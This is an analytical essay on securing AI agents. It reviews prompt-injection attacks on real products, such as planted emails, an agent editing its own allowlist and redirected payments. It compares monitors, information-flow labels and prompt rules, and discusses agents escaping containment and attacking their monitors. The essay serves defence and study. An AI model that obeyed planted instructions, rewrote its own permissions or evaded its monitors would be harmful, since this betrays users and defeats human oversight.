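*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also examines eleven attacks on real products, including SpAIware and the Claude Code leak. A table marks which of five security principles each attack violated, and the text describes each attack separately. The two don't quite agree:

| Principle | Attacks marked in the table | Attacks where the description names it |
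|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 |

In the description of SpAIware, for instance, least privilege is listed because the app could contact any server at any time, but it isn't marked in the table. The descriptions and the table also differ for the code editor Cursor and the browsing agent ChatGPT Operator. EchoLeak isn't among the eleven attacks. The table's Copilot entry is a 2024 attack in which the user had to click a link.

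The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is less impressive than it looks because the researchers define a violation broadly. They count it as a violation when an agent accepts instructions from an unknown source, as well as when it leaks private data. Nearly every successful indirect prompt injection would meet that definition.

The researchers also assigned the marks in hindsight, in a paper arguing for these principles. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper. Since the sample contains only successful attacks, it can't show how often a control works. A mark doesn't mean following the principle would have been enough, or even possible. For the attack on ChatGPT Operator, the paper recommends sandboxing or information-flow control but says building such a mechanism for these models is still an open problem.

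The table is more useful as a checklist. One of its less common marks is tamper resistance, which matters because any permission system fails if the agent can rewrite the permissions. The mark applies to Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. A planted command could make Amp add commands to the list it was allowed to run without approval.

### How the controls depend on one another

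Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm when a label is wrong. Labels can also catch misuse of a permission the task requires. Microsoft's triage agent would need both controls if it had to read private source code.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that filtering out malicious text treats only a symptom if the agent's authority remains unlimited, and that limiting this authority without tracking untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause.

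Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated what happens when labels fail. Their simulated model obeyed every planted command and tried many variations. A monitor limited its permissions, and a human reviewer checked actions that were severe or that followed untrusted text. They then reduced the share of attacks in which the system remembered that it had read untrusted text. They scored the worst action in each attack from 0 to 10 and averaged the scores:

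| Attacks in which the label survived | Average harm, permissions specific to each task | Average harm, looser permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 2.08 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 2.38 |

With task-specific permissions, average harm rose to 0.69 when the labels failed completely, the same as with those permissions alone. But labels could not make up for missing permission rules. With 80% of the rules in place, labels and review reduced average harm from 1.62 to 0.80. With no rules, average harm was 10 with or without labels and review, because the attacker could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake.

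The simulation shows how the layers would interact under its assumptions, including that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests. It does not measure the performance of real reviewers or real labelling software.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) provides experimental evidence that permissions need to depend on where data comes from. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and a planted message supplies a different account. ToolFence blocks the payment because it requires the account number to come from the bill.

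They tested the system with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, a benchmark Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. Against the full system, 5.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 24.0% when the checks on sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, were removed. The checks had little effect on usefulness. Under attack, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks with them and 45.0% without.

The results with FIDES showed that instruction–data separation makes the other two controls less disruptive, because the monitor blocks fewer legitimate actions. If the separation fails, the permissions and label checks still apply.

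### What remains when all three work

Some harm involves no forbidden action. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction never to mention the email, so Copilot left it out of the sources it cited. An employee reading the answer would have had no sign that an outsider had influenced it. Software could make such concealment harder by listing everything the model retrieved, whether or not the model mentions it, but the user would still have to notice that something was wrong.

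False memories can similarly distort ChatGPT's later answers even if no data leaves the system. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do not prevent such harms, and that CaMeL's designers explicitly say it does not aim to prevent them. They also expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

An attacker can also alter the content of an action the user wanted, as with the schedule sent to John Doe. Aljumaily and colleagues observed a similar problem when they tested two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 13 tasks. The models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks. A monitor with task-specific permissions and a rule against leaking confidential data reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 1.3% and 7.7%.

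All of the successful attacks were on one of the thirteen tasks, in which the agent had to write a report about pressure readings. The planted text made it falsely report that the pressure was normal. Every attack on this task succeeded against the larger model, which accounts for the 7.7%. The monitor could not stop these attacks because writing the report was the agent's job.

How serious this is depends on who reads the report. Aljumaily and colleagues rated harm by the tool involved, so any unauthorised file write in their simulation scored 3 out of 10, regardless of its contents. The average of 0.69 for permissions alone comes entirely from such writes, on three of the 13 tasks. If a false safety report scored 9 instead, the average would be about 2.1.

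Defences in the model can help with these attacks. When Aljumaily and colleagues added spotlighting and a detector to the monitor, no attack succeeded against either model. The larger model still completed all of its ordinary tasks, but the smaller one completed 44%, down from 71% with the monitor alone. These attacks were fixed, and adaptive attacks have broken both kinds of defence before.

Attackers can also combine permitted actions into a harmful result. Li and colleagues tested this with AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread misleading text over several records, each making the next step look like a normal part of the job. ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4% with one model and from 82.1% to 38.3% with another. With a third model, GPT-4.1 mini, 20.1% of the attacks still succeeded. Some of the successful attacks used actions that fit the agent's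 rules. In others, the model that reviews requests for new permissions misclassified a malicious action as a necessary step and granted too much access.

In a separate test of ToolFence's permission checks, all five harmful requests it wrongly allowed came from one banking task. The user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, and the source check passed because the number came from the user. A label based on origin cannot distinguish an account the user has good reason to name from one a fraudster persuaded them to name.

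Narisetty and colleagues think the next important test of these systems is an attack that uses only authorised actions. Results from ToolFence and the false pressure reports suggest such attacks can succeed. A developer can limit the damage by capping payments or making actions reversible. For a large payment to a new account, the user could also confirm the details through a channel the attacker can't write to, such as a phone number already on file.

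## Architectural controls compared with written policies

An architectural control is a limit that a system's design enforces regardless of the model's output, such as a missing tool or a blocked network address. Many organisations also try to control agents with written rules. Security researchers often argue that architectural controls protect a system much better than written rules do. This argument is easy to misunderstand because people call both "policy".

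### Three meanings of "policy"

A written policy is an organisation's document about what people and systems should do. A prompt rule is an instruction to the model, which developers put in the system prompt or in a text file that the agent reads when it starts. An enforced rule is in machine-readable form, and a reference monitor applies it before an action happens. One requirement can take all three forms:

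| Form | Example | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Share confidential information only with people authorised to see it | Employees, managers and auditors |
| Prompt rule | Never post confidential information in a channel with unauthorised members | The model |
| Enforced rule | Stop a message if any member of the channel lacks permission to read it | The reference monitor |

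Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel is an enforced rule, written in a language for access rules called Rego. Once untrusted text has entered the agent's context, the monitor fetches the channel's current membership list and subtracts everyone who may read the message. If *M* is the set of members and *R* is the set of permitted readers, the monitor calculates *M* \ *R*. Suppose the members are Ana, Ben and Caro, and only Ana and Ben may read the message:

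{Ana, Ben, Caro} \ {Ana, Ben} = {Caro}

The result is not empty, so the monitor stops the call and prompts the user to decide whether to reveal the message to Caro. The calculation does not depend on how the model interprets "confidential".

The published rule also has a weakness. If a fault made Teams return an empty membership list, *M* \ *R* would be empty, and the monitor would allow the message. A developer could fix this with one extra condition. An enforced rule can still be wrong, but people can find this kind of mistake by reading the rule, whereas they cannot read how a model understands a prompt.

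### The argument for enforcement

The case for architectural controls has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A written policy or prompt rule protects a system only if its reader complies.
2. An attacker can talk a model out of complying.
3. An attacker who fails can try again.
4. A reference monitor checks the requested action, whatever the model has concluded.
5. The monitor therefore gives stronger protection against forbidden actions.

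In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and their co-authors argue that plain-English instructions depend too much on context for a model's reading of them to be the only thing that authorises an action. They claim three advantages for explicit, enforced policies. First, people can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it. Second, people can check the rules and the enforcing software against a specification, instead of only trying known attacks. Third, people can tighten the rules without losing earlier protection, because permitting fewer actions leaves every existing prohibition in place.

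The claim about tightening holds only if the rules keep the same meaning and the enforcing software stays correct. Prompts don't offer even this conditional assurance, because a new sentence in a system prompt may change how the model interprets the old ones, and a developer can discover this only by testing. A tighter rule can also make a system less safe. For example, if an agent has published a private file by mistake, a new ban on deletion would stop it from taking the file down.

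In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares prompt injection to the old trick of playing a tone into a payphone to make free calls. The phone companies stopped this by separating data from commands. Schneier thinks developers cannot do the same with language models, because the models are useful for their ability to change their behaviour in response to text. He expects defences to remain piecemeal, and mentions access controls only briefly, as something that can help in some cases.

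"Rules fail at the prompt, succeed at the boundary" is a January 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review* sponsored by the data-security company Protegrity. According to Protegrity's own summary, *Agent Security Isn’t a Prompt Problem* (2026), the article presents prompt injection as persuasion, which better wording cannot fix. It recommends tying each agent to a real identity, limiting its tools, requiring approval for sensitive actions and keeping logs. Protegrity sells products that protect sensitive data, apply access policies and support audits, so it would benefit if companies took this advice.

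The article is sponsored, but independent researchers recommend much of its advice. However, its main example, in which an AI agent carried out most of an espionage campaign, only weakly supports the remedy. The attackers were the agent's users and would have chosen its permissions themselves, so a rule that limits an agent to what its user needs would not have stopped them. The Frontier Model Forum separates the problem of attackers using agents as tools from that of attacks on other people's agents.

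The academic advocates also have interests at stake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* has co-authors who work at Google and Nvidia, and much of the group's research is on the kind of control the paper recommends. However, readers can assess the argument without having to trust the people making it.

### How well the premises hold

Written policies depend on readers to follow them, and people have reasons to comply. An employer can discipline someone who ignores the rules, and an auditor may discover the breach later. An AI agent cannot be fired, and an outsider who plants a command in an email the agent reads never agreed to the policy.

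Prompt rules can work well when nobody is attacking. Gillen's *From prompt rules to failing tests* describes an experiment meant to show that coding agents forget written instructions, but current models followed explicit rules surprisingly well. Gillen still recommends automated checks, partly because compliance is hard to see. Some sessions broke a rule, passed every functional test and ended with a clean summary of the work. Compliance also varied with the model, and an instruction file that worked with a current model failed almost every time with one from the previous generation.

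These were rules about how to organise code, and nobody was trying to make the models break them. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt rule can guide a cooperative model well, but not how the same rule would perform against an attacker. Pirch and colleagues note that skills are limited in a related way because the model still chooses the tool calls, so one skill can lead to different actions in different contexts.

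The adaptive attacks on trained models are strong evidence that attackers can write inputs that make a model violate a written policy. Making the model deterministic, so that it always gives the same output for the same input, would not solve the problem because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, the attacker can change the input.

*Agentic AI and Security* quotes a later, stronger claim by Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." This is probably too strong for the narrowest designs. For example, a command planted in a tool's results cannot influence an action-selector agent. But this design does not remove the risk from untrusted training data, which Schneier also counts as a source of attacks.

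Retrying helps an attacker much less against a monitor than against a model. A model that resisted one phrasing may comply with another, but phrasing does not affect the monitor, which returns the same decision for the same call in the same circumstances. An attacker can still try different calls to find one that the rules fail to cover.

A gap in an enforced rule can be worse than an occasional lapse by a model, because attackers can exploit it every time. Claude Code's list of safe commands allowed network lookups on every computer that used it. An attacker still had to persuade the model to request a lookup, but the approval check would not block it. However, the developer can close a gap in an enforced rule with one change, while training a model to refuse one phrasing may leave many others that work.

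A monitor can check every action regardless of the model's conclusions only if mediation is complete, meaning that no action can bypass the monitor. This protection also fails if the monitor is itself a language model, because an attacker may be able to manipulate that model too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that an attacker can optimise separate attacks against an agent and the model guarding it, then combine them to defeat both. A monitor written in ordinary code can consult a model, but the model's output should not be enough to permit an action that the rules forbid.

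Requiring human approval makes a control depend again on someone who can be persuaded. In the Teams example, the monitor enforces the pause, but the user decides whether Caro sees the message. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approval requests may create an illusion of oversight if people just click through them.

With these qualifications, the conclusion follows for any particular action that a rule forbids. If *a* is such an action, the chance that it happens is

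P(*a* happens) = P(model requests *a*) × P(monitor allows *a* | model requests *a*)

With only a prompt rule, nothing stops the request, so the last factor is 1. A monitor can lower it but not raise it. If the rule is correct and every route to *a* passes through the monitor, the last factor is 0 and the model's weakness no longer matters for that action. The comparison assumes the agent is otherwise the same, but a developer who trusts the monitor might give the agent more tools, which could increase the overall risk.

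The formula also covers only harm that requires a forbidden action. Schneier imagines a traffic camera whose AI model ignores a car's number plate because someone held up a carefully worded sign. The harm comes from the model failing to act, so a monitor has no request to block. He suggests a narrower model that can only read number plates. That is also an architectural control, but it works by removing the model's ability to follow the sign.

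### Who decides what the rule should be

A monitor can enforce rules, but people have to decide what an organisation should keep secret and who should be allowed to approve a payment. Organisations usually record these decisions in written policies. One objection to replacing written policies with architectural controls is therefore that the enforced rules depend on the written ones.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires an authorised user, administrator or developer to set the policy, and forbids outside content from expanding the agent's permissions. A person can then decide what to permit in advance, without being exposed to an attacker's text. With a prompt rule, the model has to interpret the rule again each time, often just after reading such text.

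Software can also enforce a decision that nobody made deliberately. In Microsoft's sales example, Marco cannot see the figures because Priya did not copy him into her email. She may have meant to exclude him or simply forgotten him, but the monitor treats both cases alike. Basing access on an email's existing recipients saves the company from writing a rule for every email, but it also means that people's emailing habits determine who can see the information.

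An employee can usually understand an instruction not to take harmful actions or share sensitive data, but such an instruction is hard to express as a formal rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that the meanings of "harmful" and "sensitive" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. For example, a diagnosis may be sensitive in a message to an employer but necessary in a message to a doctor.

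Designers usually replace the concept of harm with something that software can check. For example, a rule cannot identify every harmful payment, but it can limit payments to approved accounts and to $500 each. These limits will block some useful payments and allow some harmful ones. Microsoft's rule of thumb, which avoids defining harm, is that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a mistake or an attack. A designer can therefore go through the agent's abilities and ask what would happen if an attacker chose when to use each one.

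This method works well for actions with fairly clear effects, such as making a payment or deleting a file, but much less well for text, as the false pressure reports showed. A prompt rule or training may be the only practical way to influence what a report contains, with a person checking it when the consequences are serious.

### What documents do that a monitor cannot

Written policies also assign responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing agents among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, the services that agents contact, and users. For example, a deployer can limit an agent's access, while a user decides which accounts to connect. A monitor that blocks unauthorised payments cannot determine who should compensate a customer when an authorised payment goes wrong.

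Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes one such document, the company's Responsible AI Standard. A recent revision has separate chapters for developers and deployers and adds safeguards for higher-risk uses. A standard like this can require a team to test an agent and name the person who must approve its release, but it does not prevent the agent from sending an email.

Auditors also need documents, because an enforced rule shows what the system permits but not what the organisation intended. An auditor who knew that Claude Code's approval requests were meant to stop data from reaching unknown addresses could see that the exceptions for network lookups were a mistake. Without knowing that purpose, the auditor might think the exceptions were deliberate.

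Enforced rules can make an audit more reliable. If the monitor records each request, the rule it applied and the result, an auditor can compare these records with the written policy. A prompt rule leaves much weaker evidence, since a model's summary reporting no violations does not prove that the model complied. The records have to be outside the agent's control, or a hijacked agent could alter them.

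Written policies are useful only if someone acts on them. OpenAI knew about false memories in ChatGPT, and Cline had been warned about its triage agent, weeks or months before either company fixed the resulting leak. A written procedure with a deadline and a responsible person might have shortened both delays, which no rule inside the agent could have done.

### The cost of strict controls

Strict controls can make an agent much less useful, as label checks did on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes an agent that updates a calendar each day from its user's inbox. Withdrawing the agent's permissions after every run would be safer, but the user would have to grant them again the next day, which would remove much of the agent's value.

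A control can also weaken security if people get so tired of it that they turn it off. The Forum thinks deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well. It suggests adding classifiers that detect suspicious inputs and outputs, even though these sometimes fail. The Forum's members are AI developers with a commercial reason to avoid strict limits, but FIDES and Progent also reduced usefulness in some tests.

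Some limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness. Several developers offer a "logged out" mode for browsing agents, in which the agent can read websites without using the user's accounts. This mode works almost as well for comparing headphone prices, and it prevents a malicious page from making the agent buy something with a saved card. However, it is useless for paying a bill. Developers can therefore preserve much of an agent's usefulness by matching the limits to the task, although somebody has to identify the task correctly.

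Whether a monitor seems restrictive also depends on the alternative. Tests of Prudentia showed that a monitor can give an agent more freedom than requiring human approval for every consequential action. If a company would otherwise let the agent run unsupervised, the agent will complete fewer tasks with a monitor, but at less risk.

### Whether capable models can defeat containment

A sufficiently capable agent might find a flaw in the software that confines it. This risk exists even without an outside attacker, because an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

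*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to incomplete controls and argues that it does not show containment to be ineffective in general. This is a fair reading of one incident, but the same reasoning could excuse every future failure, because any escape reveals some flaw in the implementation. A better test of the argument is whether developers can build sufficiently complete controls around real systems. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

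The paper also calls for designers to treat the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, which is another reason to keep the trusted computing base small. As models get better at finding software flaws, designs that were adequate for earlier models may no longer be enough.

Prompt rules are still not a safer substitute, because a model that can break through a monitor can also ignore an instruction. The objection better supports combining containment with training and human supervision, since containment is less likely to fail when the model isn't looking for a way around it.

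### What official guidance and law require

Official bodies generally expect organisations to have both written policies and technical controls. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, is one of several existing frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum considers relevant to agents. Each group of controls starts with a requirement for written policies and procedures. The access-control group also includes least privilege and a reference monitor with the properties that Anderson's panel described in 1972. However, NIST leaves the reference monitor out of its standard baselines, so an organisation can meet even the strictest baseline without one.

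According to Red Hat, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes voluntary guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection as the top security risk for generative AI. In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, OWASP recommends prompt rules that define the model's role, but also least privilege and human approval for high-risk actions. It advises developers to enforce authorisation in the systems that receive an agent's requests instead of relying on the model, which is close to the argument for a reference monitor.

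The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. David C, the technical director who described models as confusable deputies, advises designers to focus more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do than on trying to keep all malicious text away from the model. His advice is also guidance and does not create a legal duty.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act creates legal duties, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in recruitment or credit scoring. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Under the article, technical measures should, where appropriate, address attacks that include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

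A planted command that changes what an agent does seems to fit the attacks that Article 15 describes, though the article does not mention prompt injection. Because the article calls for technical solutions, a company would struggle to meet the requirement with a written policy alone. The article does not specify a reference monitor or information-flow labels, so the company would have to show that its chosen measures suit the risk. The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary email assistant may not be one.

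Article 17 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document their quality management in written policies, procedures and instructions, and to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to record events automatically. A provider therefore needs a technical defence, a record of what the system did and a document that identifies who is responsible.

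### Microsoft's code of conduct and Nadella's essay

Two Microsoft texts from autumn 2026 illustrate different ways to control a model. In September, the company's AI division published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

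Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so at that stage it was a written policy. If Microsoft trains models on a later version, the code will affect their behaviour more deeply than a sentence in a prompt would, but it will still work only if the models comply.

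The following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a design that does not depend on compliance. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) compares a model to a powerful employee who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. Companies already manage such employees by checking their identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. Nadella wants companies to treat models the same way and to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

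Nadella therefore wants the controls on a model's access and actions to be outside the model. He also wants companies to keep tamper-proof, human-readable records so that they can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's account. Models can test one another, but he warns that using one opaque model to watch another only produces "nested black boxes". He insists on being able to read a model's written reasoning, but acknowledges that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

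The code tells the model to accept shutdown, whereas Nadella assumes that someone has already compromised the model and wants an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop it mid-task. A working brake stops the model whether or not it accepts shutdown, but if the brake has a flaw, a model that has learned to accept shutdown is less likely to exploit it.

The texts do not contradict each other, since Nadella explicitly sets aside the problem of giving models the right aims. The code could also influence behaviour that no monitor checks, such as whether an agent's report is honest. But a company that could adopt only one approach for an agent with access to payments would have better reason to choose Nadella's, because it could test a payment limit before deployment without having to estimate how often the model would follow a principle under attack.

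Nadella has a commercial interest in this approach. He recommends that no important result depend on a single model, and Microsoft sells access to models from several companies, along with software for managing them. Microsoft's own products do not yet fully meet the standard he describes. It announced label checks for GitHub's command-line coding agent as an experimental feature that users had to turn on. The checks covered only selected tools from GitHub's own server, so calls to other tools could go ahead without them.
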